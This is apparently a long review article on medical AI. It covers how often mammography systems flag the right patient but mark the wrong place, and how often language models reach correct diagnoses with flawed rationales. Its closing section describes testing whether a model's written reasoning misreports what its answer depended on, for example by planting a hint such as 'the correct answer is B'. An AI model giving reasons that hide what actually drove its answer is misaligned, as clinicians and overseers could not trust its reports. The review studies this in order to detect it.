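The researchers proposed having a program judge the heat maps instead. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. The program learned to tell from a heat map whether the network that produced it used the shortcut. On maps from networks it had not seen, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the shortcuts, often in forms that people couldn't see. But the program had learned from networks with the same shortcut, and a hospital could not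 create those examples without already knowing what the shortcut was.

### Telling a bad model from a bad explanation

When a heat map misses the lesion, Saporta and colleagues worry most that testers will reject a good model because of a bad map. Overlap scores can't show whether the model or the map is at fault, but two tests on the same image often can. The tester hides the lesion in one test and the area marked by the heat map in the other, then compares each drop in the model's score with the effect of hiding other areas of the same size.

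| Heat map marks | Hiding the lesion | Hiding the marked area | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another area | Little effect | Answer changes | The model relies on the other area, and the map is right |
| Another area | Answer changes | Little effect | The model relies on the lesion, and the map is wrong |
| Another area | Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needs both, and the map shows only part of the evidence |
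| Another area | Little effect | Little effect | Either area may be enough, or the model uses a third; hide both together |
| The lesion | Answer changes | Same test | The model and the map both pass |
| The lesion | Little effect | Same test | The model has other evidence that the map leaves out |

In the first row, an expert still has to decide whether the other area is a shortcut or a real sign of disease. Clustering can show whether the pattern recurs in other patients, and adding the suspected shortcut to healthy scans can confirm that it changes the model's answers.

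Hiding the lesion is also the best available check for unsuspected shortcuts. If a classifier still outputs "pneumothorax" after an editor has removed every visible sign of one, it must be using something else, and the tester can detect the problem without knowing what that is. A developer could run this test on every true positive in which the lesion has been outlined, including those whose heat maps look right.

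## How often do medical imaging systems flag the right patient but mark the wrong place?

Breast screening has the best data, because biopsies establish where each cancer was and screening programmes follow women for years. Several teams have compared those locations with the marks that AI products put on the mammograms. The products nearly always marked the right place for cancers that radiologists had also found. Among cancers that radiologists had missed but the products correctly flagged, the mark was in the wrong place in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, and in 7 out of 10 in one small American group.

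Most evaluations still don't test whether the system marks the right place. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports an AUC of 0.92 for a commercial system in Norway, but not where the system placed its marks.

Unlike the chest X-ray classifiers with added heat maps described earlier, some mammography products derive their score for a whole examination from the scores of individual regions. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, uses the score of the most suspicious region (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). A Google tool likewise uses the highest score among its boxes. A misplaced mark from such a system usually shows what triggered the flag. If Transpara marks an old surgical scar in a woman whose cancer is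 elsewhere, the scar probably triggered the flag, and the flag is right by coincidence.

Each failure ratio below is calculated from published counts by dividing the number of correctly flagged cancers marked only in the wrong place by the total number of correctly flagged cancers. The ratios are based only on location, not on an expert's review of the misplaced marks.

### Cancers that radiologists had found

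In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers later ran AI on the stored images, so its marks couldn't have influenced the original readings.

In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) used a version of Transpara that scores examinations from 1 to 10. It had given a 10 to 880 of 949 cancers found at screening. Four radiologists reviewed a random sample of 126 of these, and the AI had marked the cancer in all of them. The mark was right in both standard views of the breast (from above and at an angle) in 100 cases and in only one view in the other 26, which the team also counted as correct.

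*Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection* (Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial model and a Norwegian research model on about 129,000 examinations. Both models correctly marked all the screen-detected cancers they identified. A later review, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), found that among 120 cancers that both models had scored in their top 5%, each model marked the wrong place once, on the same cancer.

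Even a sample of 126 with no failures is compatible with a true ratio of up to about 3%. The review methods also favored the AI somewhat, because reviewers knew where the cancer was when they judged whether a mark matched it, and extra marks on healthy tissue didn't count against the AI. Koch's team and the 2026 review also included only high-scoring cancers, which are probably the easiest to locate.

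### How human readers compare

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI from Lunit with 1,258 human readers, scoring both on whether they marked the right location as well as whether they classified each breast correctly. Of the readers, 55% were radiologists and most of the rest were specially trained radiographers. The 600 cases came from a quality-assurance test that British mammogram readers have to take. They were deliberately difficult, and 318 of the 1,200 breasts contained cancer. Lunit funded the research but, according to the paper, had no part in producing it.

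When the scoring also required the right location, the AI's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929 and the average human AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.851. Both drops were statistically significant, and the human drop was about twice as large.

Part of each fall is unrelated to misplaced marks, because the 318 breasts contained 328 separate cancers and a reader could mark one cancer correctly but miss a second in the same breast. The published counts still put an upper limit on the failure ratio. At the developer's recommended threshold, the AI flagged 282 of the breasts with cancer and correctly marked 287 cancers. Since there were only ten more cancers than breasts, those 287 must have been in at least 277 different breasts. At most five flagged breasts therefore had no correctly marked cancer, so the ratio is at most 1.8%.

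The average human reader recalled 278 of these breasts and correctly marked 273 cancers, which must have been in 263 to 273 breasts. The reader therefore recalled 5 to 15 breasts for the wrong spot, or 1.8% to 5.4% of those recalled. This makes the AI at least about as good as the average reader at marking the cancer in a correctly recalled breast. The human range is approximate because the study left 61 of 7,015 sets of readings out of the location analysis.

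### A count from everyday use at Johns Hopkins

Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 women screened at Johns Hopkins, a multi-site American academic hospital. Ten radiologists read the mammograms and could see Transpara's marks. They found 187 cancers and missed 18 that came to light within a year. Of the missed cancers, nine were found on MRI scans of high-risk women, eight were found as lumps, and one was found on a chest CT scan.

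In the table, "flagged" means Transpara rated the examination as intermediate or elevated risk. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Group | Cancers | Flagged | Correctly marked | Flagged but marked elsewhere | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 205 | 188 | 175 | 13 | 6.9% |
| Found by radiologists | 187 | 178 | 172 | 6 | 3.4% |
| Missed by radiologists | 18 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 70% |
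| No earlier surgery or biopsy clip | 164 | 151 | 142 | 9 | 6.0% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 21 | 19 | 17 | 2 | 10.5% |
| Biopsy clip only | 20 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 11.1% |

The AI's sensitivity was 92% when scored by examination and 85% when scored by location. In 6.9% of cancers (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 11.5%), it flagged the right examination but marked the wrong place. This is probably the most useful single figure for a working clinic, because it covers every cancer in the study.

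The 70% figure is much less certain, with an interval from 40% to 89%, but the difference between found and missed cancers is far too large to be due to chance. Some of that difference comes from how the groups formed. A correct mark may have prompted a radiologist to recall a woman, whose cancer then counted as found, so the missed group disproportionately contains cancers where the AI gave no useful help. The failure ratio is therefore probably lower than 70% among cancers that radiologists would miss without AI.

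Only one of the 18 missed cancers was in an examination with an elevated score, the AI's highest category. All three correctly marked cancers had intermediate scores, so the mark in that examination was also in the wrong place.

Women with earlier surgery or a biopsy clip (a tiny marker left in the breast after a biopsy) had higher ratios, but each group's ratio is based on only two failures. A real difference is plausible because Transpara marks at most two findings per view, and Ambinder and colleagues suggest that scars and clips could use up both marks, leaving none for the cancer.

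### Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen

An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Case-level scoring counts an AI flag on the earlier mammogram as correct, even though a fast-growing tumour might not have existed when the mammogram was taken.

In Norway, Koch and colleagues reviewed 120 interval cancers that had received an AI score of 10 and found that the AI had marked the right place in 93. In the 2025 study by Martiniussen and colleagues, the commercial model marked the right place in 56 of 68 interval cancers and the research model in 54. *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Interval Breast Cancer Detection* (Nanaa, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for a Lunit product, which flagged 121 of 514 interval cancers and marked the right place in 93 of the 121. The team counted any overlap between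 the AI's heat map and the cancer as correct, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps out with spotting, localizing interval breast cancers*.

The result was worse for breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of Transpara flagged 27 of 46 interval cancers, but marked the right place in only 16 and the wrong place in 11. A stricter rule may partly explain this, because the researchers counted a match only if the AI's highest-scoring region overlapped the cancer.

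*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest British study. The team, which included Google staff, ran Google's tool on stored mammograms from 45,602 women and followed the women for over three years, so they could include cancers found at the next screening round as well as interval cancers. The tool flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, but it marked the cancer in the right place in 16% and 15%. Between two fifths and half of the correct flags therefore had no box on the cancer.

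In a more selected group from the same study, pairs of human readers reviewed disputed cases and overruled the tool on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and the tool had failed to mark it in 36 of those 84.

Some studies report how many cancers the AI located but not how many it flagged, so they don't give a failure ratio. *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Bahl, Langarica and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Lunit product located 282 of 334 screen-detected cancers and 73 of 224 interval cancers. Location scoring excludes cases like one in RSNA's press release for the study, *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025). A 58-year-old woman found a lump in her left breast eight months after a negative screen. The AI had given that screen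 a score of 89 out of 100, but for a stable surgical scar in her right breast. If scored by examination, without regard to location, this would have counted as a cancer that the AI caught and the radiologist missed.

The next table puts the usable counts together. Warren's numbers are approximate because the paper gives rounded percentages.

| Cancers | Source | Flagged | Marked elsewhere | Failure ratio |
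|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | Koch and colleagues | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| Found at screening | Martiniussen and colleagues, May 2026, each model | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Found at screening | Ambinder and colleagues | 178 | 6 | 3.4% |
| Test cases, AI | Taib and colleagues | 282 | 0 to 5 | 0% to 1.8% |
| Test cases, average human reader | Taib and colleagues | 278 | 5 to 15 | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| Interval, commercial model | Martiniussen and colleagues, 2025 | 68 | 12 | 18% |
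| Interval, research model | Martiniussen and colleagues, 2025 | 68 | 14 | 21% |
| Interval | Koch and colleagues | 120 | 27 | 22.5% |
| Interval | Nanaa and colleagues | 121 | 28 | 23% |
| Interval, tomosynthesis | Moshina and colleagues | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Interval | Warren and colleagues | about 37 | about 15 | 41% |
| Found at the next screening round | Warren and colleagues | about 68 | about 33 | 48% |
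| Missed by radiologists who saw the AI's marks | Ambinder and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The studies used different thresholds, matching rules and mixtures of women, so these rows don't rank the products. A product's overall ratio also depends on the share of hard cancers in the sample. In Koch's data, 880 of the 1,002 cancers with a score of 10 were screen-detected. If the review results hold for all of them, the overall ratio was about 3%, compared with 22.5% for interval cancers.

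### Why the failures follow visibility

The same pattern appears among interval cancers alone, which makes it less likely that the cause is something else about these cancers, such as their biology, rather than how hard they are to see. Koch's reviewers looked back at each screening mammogram, knowing where the cancer was, and judged how visible it had been.

| What the reviewers saw at the cancer site | Interval cancers scored 10 | Marked elsewhere | Failure ratio |
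|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious abnormality | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| A subtle sign that might justify recall | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| A non-specific sign | 38 | 7 | 18% |
| Nothing that counted as abnormal | 56 | 19 | 34% |

The reviewers could see the AI's marks while making these judgements. A mark on the right spot may have made them more likely to see a faint abnormality there, which would exaggerate the trend.

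Results from other studies are mostly similar. In a study by Lång and colleagues, whose team included a ScreenPoint employee, the AI correctly marked 83 of 96 high-scoring interval cancers that were at least faintly visible in retrospect. At a stricter threshold that would flag only about 1% of all screening examinations, it marked all 20 correctly. In Yu, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, the AI located 35% to 68% of cancers in the visible categories and 0% to 50% in the others. It also flagged 90% of the cancers that radiologists had missed through a reading error, so at least a quarter of those flags were probably for the wrong place.

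An AI system can mark the wrong place even when the cancer is visible. In the tomosynthesis study, the AI flagged seven cancers that were obvious in retrospect but marked the wrong place for two of them. One of the two was an 18 mm tumour visible as a mass. The AI's mark was elsewhere and scored 43 out of 100, just above the minimum for showing a mark.

The clearest evidence comes from following the same women over time. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) selected women with screen-detected cancer whose two previous examinations had both scored in an AI model's top 10%. Two radiologists compared the AI's marks at all three examinations with where the cancer was eventually found.

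| Time of mammogram | Commercial model: correctly marked | Research model: correctly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before diagnosis | 26 of 43 | 27 of 47 |
| Two years before diagnosis | 35 of 43 | 35 of 47 |
| At diagnosis | 42 of 43 | 44 of 47 |

The share of flags with a misplaced mark fell from about 40% to between 2% and 6% as the tumours grew. Whenever a mark on an earlier mammogram was misplaced, the radiologists could see nothing at the site of the future cancer.

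### Luck, general risk or an unseen sign

When an AI flags a woman who later develops cancer but marks the wrong place, it may have been right by chance, in which case it would have marked the same harmless spot if she had stayed healthy. The mark may instead reflect a general risk, such as dense tissue throughout the breast. Or the AI may have responded to a real sign of the cancer that radiologists can't see.

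Luck is the easiest of these to estimate. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI marks correctly and *f* the share of cancer-free women it flags. If harmless tissue triggers a mark equally often in women with and without cancer, the AI will also flag a fraction *f* of the women whose cancer it fails to mark. This gives

failure ratio expected from luck = (1 − *s*)*f* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

At Johns Hopkins, Transpara flagged 9,255 of 24,222 cancer-free women, or 38%. It failed to mark 15 of the 18 cancers that radiologists missed, but still flagged 7 of the 15 women who had those unmarked cancers. At the 38% rate, it would have flagged about 6 of them by chance.

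| Cancers | *s* | *f* | Expected from luck | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, found by radiologists | 92% | 38% | 3% | 3% |
| Johns Hopkins, missed by radiologists | 17% | 38% | 66% | 70% |
| Koch and colleagues, interval | 30% | about 10% | 19% | 22.5% |
| Nanaa and colleagues, interval | 18% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
| Warren and colleagues, interval | 16% | 7% | 27% | 41% |
| Warren and colleagues, next round | 15% | 7% | 28% | 48% |

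Chance accounts for nearly all of the Johns Hopkins failures. With a threshold low enough to flag more than a third of healthy women, an AI will often flag a woman with cancer because of something unrelated to the cancer. The formula also explains much of the link with visibility. If the AI marks nearly every cancer, there are few women with unmarked cancers for it to flag by accident.

Chance explains only about half of the misplaced marks in the two British studies. Nanaa and colleagues report the excess directly, with 9.3 false marks per 100 mammograms from women who later had interval cancers, compared with 4.8 per 100 normal mammograms. Some of the excess in Warren's study could come from missing data, since 5.5% of the cancers had no recorded location.

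General risk could reasonably explain the rest. Dense breasts make cancer both more likely and harder to see, and 80% of the women with interval cancer in Lång's study had them. In the May 2026 review by Martiniussen and colleagues, about 70% of the marks on high-scoring mammograms from women without cancer were on calcifications. These specks of calcium are usually benign, but clusters are associated with a somewhat higher risk of breast cancer. Google's tool scores each box partly from features of all four mammograms together, so a high-risk pattern across the breasts might also push a box on harmless tissue over the threshold.

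The correct marks are better evidence than the wrong ones that the models detect signs radiologists cannot see. In the June 2026 study, radiologists looking at images from four years before diagnosis saw nothing at the future cancer site in 27 of the women flagged by the commercial model. The model had marked that site in 10 of them. For the research model, the figure was 13 of 33. A mark placed without information about the cancer would be in the wrong breast about half the time, and usually in the wrong part of the correct breast, so luck is unlikely to produce this many matches. The number of matches may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers knew where the cancer was later found and accepted a match in either view.

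A mark far from the tumour is harder to explain as a sign of it. It would be useful to compare the number of misplaced marks in the same breast as the later cancer with the number in the opposite breast. The numbers should be about equal if the system flagged the patient by luck or because of general risk, but higher in the same breast if it detected a subtle change around a developing tumour.

What a clinic could do with the flag depends on why the system flagged the right patient but marked the wrong place. If the flag was right by luck, following it up means investigating a harmless scar. If it reflects general risk, the marked spot is still a poor target for a biopsy, but a scan of both breasts might be worthwhile. Offering that widely would be expensive. RSNA's article *AI identifies interval breast cancer* includes an estimate that calling back 20% of women would require capacity for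 440,000 extra MRI or contrast-enhanced scans.

### Applying the figures to other scans

The mammography percentages don't apply directly to products that look for fractures, brain haemorrhages, lung nodules or tuberculosis. The luck formula can give a rough estimate of a product's failure ratio if its answer comes from the regions it marks. A hypothetical fracture detector that correctly marks 95% of fractures and flags 10% of healthy patients should have a failure ratio of about 0.5%. For a hypothetical nodule detector that correctly marks 70% of patients' nodules and flags 40% of healthy patients, the ratio should be about 15%.

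The formula doesn't apply to a classifier with a heat map added afterwards, because the map can be wrong even when the classifier has used the lesion. The New Delhi group's ratios fit this distinction, at 2.2% for the box-drawing detector and 13.3% for the classifier with heat maps.

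## How often do language models reach the right diagnosis with flawed reasoning?

A box on a scan expresses one claim, but a written rationale contains many, and some can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. For example, a vision-language model might correctly diagnose pneumonia but write that the white patch is in the left lung when it is in the right. Most doctors would still see how the patch supports the diagnosis. Researchers differ on whether to count such a rationale as flawed, which is partly why published rates of flawed rationales among correct or accepted diagnoses range from about 5% to about 70%. These rates measure whether a rationale is medically sound, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

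### GPT-4V on a medical image quiz

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. It used 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz that shows a medical image and offers five answers. The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, each under its own heading, so that physicians could rate the three parts separately.

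GPT-4V answered 169 of 207 questions correctly (81.6%). Physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But in 60 of the model's 169 correct answers (35.5%), the physician who checked the rationale found a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the medical knowledge in 8.9% and the reasoning in 12.4%. The model therefore gave a correct answer with no detected flaw in its rationale on 109 of the 207 questions (53%).

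The flaws varied in seriousness. One rationale did not identify two skin lesions, shown from different angles, as coming from the same disease, but it gave several good reasons for diagnosing malignant syphilis, so the diagnosis was still well supported. Another rationale did not properly rule out Argyll Robertson pupil, which produces a similar sign in the eye but has a very different cause. This is closer to an explainability failure, because evidence that fits two conditions doesn't justify choosing one of them.

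The physicians rated each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An image description could be "partially correct" if it missed minor details that had little effect on the overall interpretation. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they counted "partially correct" ratings as flaws, but they almost certainly did. Their guidelines define "incorrect" reasoning as reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, so reasoning behind a right answer could hardly be rated incorrect. Yet 12.4% of right answers had flawed reasoning. The 35.5% therefore probably includes both serious errors and small omissions. The prompt also asked the model to be concise, which may have caused some of the omissions.

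Only one physician rated each question in the main analysis. For 34 internal medicine questions, the team recruited additional physicians and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa was 0.698 for the reasoning, 0.562 for the medical knowledge and 0.470 for the image description. Agreement was weakest on the image description, where physicians reported the most flaws.

The count also seems to depend on the physician's skill. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly found flaws in a larger share of rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.917. The weaker physicians may have missed flaws, in which case the true rate is higher than 35.5%. But each specialty had one physician and its own questions, so the correlation could partly reflect differences between specialties.

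### Ten newer models in a South African hospital

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match between diagnosis and reasoning. The study, VALID, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on real patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and wrote down an agreed diagnosis and their reasons for it. A jury of three language models then scored each tested model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5.

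The Spearman correlation between the two scores, which measures how similarly they rank the answers, was 0.85 out of a possible 1. The diagnosis and reasoning scores never differed by three points or more in any of the 3,033 pairs, a puzzling total because ten models and 300 cases allow at most 3,000. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models' diagnoses can't be superficial pattern-matching.

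That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation covers wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, and wrong diagnoses with poor reasoning can account for much of it. Suppose a jury scores 100 answers. Fifty have the wrong diagnosis and score 1 for both diagnosis and reasoning. The other 50 have the right diagnosis and score 5 for it, but for reasoning 35 of them score 5 and 15 score 3. The Spearman correlation is 0.95, higher than in VALID, and no answer's two scores differ by three points or more. Yet 30% of the right diagnoses came with mediocre reasoning. VALID's results are therefore compatible with a rate like the one Jin and colleagues found.

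The scoring may also have made the two scores more similar. The same jury gave both, so a correct diagnosis could have made it more generous about the reasoning. The jury was supposed to judge how closely the reasoning matched the specialists' but, as described, it saw neither the specialists' reasoning nor the patient's clinical notes. If so, it had little except the diagnosis to go on, and it couldn't have caught an invented blood result in a rationale.

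Human raters could be lenient too. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The specialists' own reasoning relied on a CT scan that showed no bleeding. They gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5, even though it said the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage" without stating what they showed.

### Naming the wrong breast

In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026) gave the model 100 mammography examinations that had led to a biopsy. They asked it for a risk category and the suspicious side, which is easy to verify. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 61 of the examinations. The model flagged 58 of these and the radiologists flagged 50, but the model named the correct breast in only 37 of the 61.

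The 61 cases include the three cancers the model missed. Depending on how the study counted those three, the model named the wrong breast in 21 to 24 of the 58 cancers it flagged (36% to 41%). A suspicious finding in one breast doesn't justify a diagnosis of cancer in the other.

Guessing would pick the correct side about half the time, and 37 out of 61 isn't reliably better than that (the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 72%). The flags were not very informative either, because the model also flagged 35 of the 39 examinations without cancer. It flagged 93 of the 100 examinations overall, so it would have caught most cancers even if it couldn't recognize them. Dedicated mammography products nearly always marked the right place on cancers that radiologists had also found.

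### More evidence from 2026

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, also counted flaws only among correct answers. They gave questions from the Spanish exam for doctors entering specialist training to four open models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. The models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and another language model compared those reasons with published commentary by physicians. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

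In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease had newly developed clubbed fingertips. One model correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause, but it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis by claiming that the disease doesn't usually cause clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The models were no less confident when they made such errors, so a hospital couldn't use their confidence to find them. However, the count excludes the reasons given for the chosen option, so the models may have justified the right diagnosis well in some of these answers.

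*Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful counts for stronger models. Two radiologists read the reasoning that five models gave on 198 radiology questions with images and recorded whether it identified the abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro answered 170 questions correctly and failed to identify the abnormality in 23 of the 198. The paper doesn't report how many of those 23 answers were correct, so the failure rate among correct answers could be anywhere from zero to 14%. GPT-5.2 answered 142 correctly and failed to identify the abnormality in 46, so its rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%. Either rate could be zero because each model had more wrong answers than missed abnormalities.

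A similar calculation gives a much higher figure for a rheumatoid arthritis study cited in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models. The model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. Even if every wrong diagnosis had a faulty trace, about 63 of every 100 cases would combine a right diagnosis with at least one incorrect step. That is about 66% of the right diagnoses, and the share would rise to about 72% if none of the wrong diagnoses had a faulty trace.

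Other recent studies score reasoning without separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on ClinMM-Bench, which they built from 1,089 published case reports. The cases are unusually hard, and the models receive information in stages. GPT-5 did best. It got the diagnosis completely right in 34% of cases, and its reasoning included 60% of the facts in the reference reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of statements unsupported by the reference, at 8.5%. The open models generally included fewer of the reference facts and made more unsupported statements.

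Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, tested two smaller models, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 case reports. A language model scored their reasoning at 4.5 and 4.3 out of 5 for coherence but only 3.0 and 2.9 for factual accuracy, so coherent reasoning is weak evidence that the facts are right.

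### How far raters agree

An older experiment gives the clearest evidence that doctors disagree about which explanations are flawed. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 patients' complaints and a doctor's diagnosis, and asked it to explain why the diagnosis fitted the complaints. Three doctors then checked the explanations. All three accepted the diagnosis in 388 cases. At least one doctor found an error in the explanation in 30% of these cases, and at least two did in 5%.

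The three doctors individually reported errors in 20%, 7% and 9% of the explanations, so a study with a single rater could have published any of these figures. When Umerenkov and colleagues looked at the cases in detail, they found that an objection from only one doctor was often valid and that the other two had missed the problem, so the highest figure may not be an overcount.

The doctors weren't fully consistent with themselves either. More than a month later, they rated new GPT-3.5 explanations for 131 of the same patients and diagnoses. Depending on the doctor, 72% to 92% of the verdicts on whether an explanation contained errors matched the earlier ones. Some verdicts changed because the explanations were different.

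Raters agree much better on narrow questions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two radiologists independently rated 200 responses and agreed at least 97.5% of the time on each item, such as whether the text identified the abnormality. A checklist like this gives a reliable count but misses any flaw that isn't on the list.

Language models are cheaper raters, but they can pass far too many flawed outputs. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) had four language models score 142 outputs that physicians had rated as clinical failures. The models were also shown the correct diagnosis. The strictest, GPT-4o-mini, passed 48% of the failures, and a specialised medical model passed every one for which it returned a valid score.

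These judges were weaker than VALID's jury, which on average gave scores about a point lower than the human specialists did. The jury's reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the specialists' scores, compared with 0.31 for a second human panel. That panel scored only 30 cases and didn't see the patients' records, so this doesn't show that the jury was better than doctors in general. In the Spanish study, a language model graded the reasons, and no physician checked its grades. It sometimes made the opposite mistake. For three of the four models, it marked a sound reason as wrong because it misread a negatively worded option.

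### Why the rates differ

The table shows the rates for correct or accepted diagnoses. Some are ranges because the published counts don't give an exact figure.

| Source | Model | What counted as a flaw | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umerenkov and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Any error in the explanation | At least two of three doctors | 5% |
| Umerenkov and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Any error in the explanation | At least one of three doctors | 30% |
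| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Failure to identify the abnormality | Two radiologists | 0% to 14% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Failure to identify the abnormality | Two radiologists | 0% to 32% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Four small open models | Unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option | A language model | 13% to 38% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | Flaw in any of three parts | One physician per question | 35.5% |
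| Alarifi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Wrong breast named | Comparison with the known side | 36% to 41% |
| Arthritis study cited in *Reasoning4Sciences* | One model | Any clinically incorrect step | Experts | 66% to 72% |

If any error makes a rationale count as flawed, the rate of flawed rationales will be high, especially when rationales are long. In ClinMM-Bench, 8.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's statements lacked support. If such errors occurred independently, a ten-statement rationale would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. Real errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would lower that figure, but many rationales could still fail.

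Omissions can also count heavily. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), a model got zero on one criterion if it left out an alternative diagnosis that the physicians had mentioned, even one that was easy to exclude. The second test of Venugopal and colleagues is whether an expert can find a logical link between the explanation and the diagnosis, and many rationales with a minor error or omission would still pass it. None of the rates in the table comes from applying that test to a whole rationale, so the share of true explainability failures could be well below the share of flawed rationales.

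The task matters because models make many of their mistakes when reading images. In GPT-4V's correct answers, flawed image descriptions were about three times as common as flawed medical knowledge. The models in VALID also received radiologists' reports, which helped them interpret the scans. The team had mistakenly supplied the reports at a resolution too low to read at first. When it reran the cases with legible copies, six of the seven models it compared scored higher.

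Gemini 3 Pro's rates are lower than GPT-4V's 35.5%. Newer models may well reason better, but the studies also used different questions and different definitions of a flaw. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the Spanish exam study, the smallest model had the 38% rate, while the three larger ones had rates between 13% and 19%. Medical training made no clear difference, as a model tuned for medicine had a rate of 15% and the general model it was built on had a rate of 13%.

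*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) compared 17 models and found reasoning errors in 8.8% of evaluations. The rate was 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B and 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 5. Each model had about 60 evaluations, so 1.7% is one evaluation, and the true rate for any of these three could be as high as 9%. The errors were mostly in process, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and the count includes evaluations that ended in a wrong diagnosis. The strongest models in the table, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old.

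None of these rates has an equivalent for doctors. Jin and colleagues planned to rate physicians' rationales in a later study, and the ward doctors' notes in VALID didn't record their reasoning. Doctors also reach correct diagnoses for poor reasons, but we can't tell whether a rate of 35.5% is worse than theirs until someone grades their rationales by the same rules.

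## Does a model's written reasoning show what its answer depended on?

A rationale can be clinically correct but unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer. Suppose a vision-language model receives a chest X-ray and a note that the patient has a fever and a productive cough. It correctly answers "pneumonia" and cites a white patch that is visible in the right lower lung. A physician who checked the rationale would find no flaw. But the model may have used only the note, in which case it would have answered "pneumonia" even if the X-ray had shown healthy lungs.

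Reading a model's written reasoning can't reveal what its answer depended on. To find out, researchers change the input, run the model again and see whether the answer changes, much as testers hide part of an image to check a heat map.

### How the tests work

| Change | Result that counts against the stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Remove the image or swap it for another patient's | The answer stays the same, although the rationale cites findings in the image |
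| Plant a hint, such as "the correct answer is B" | The answer follows the hint, but the rationale doesn't mention it |
| Delete a fact that the rationale cites | The answer stays the same |
| Reorder the answer choices | The answer follows the position, but the rationale gives only medical reasons |

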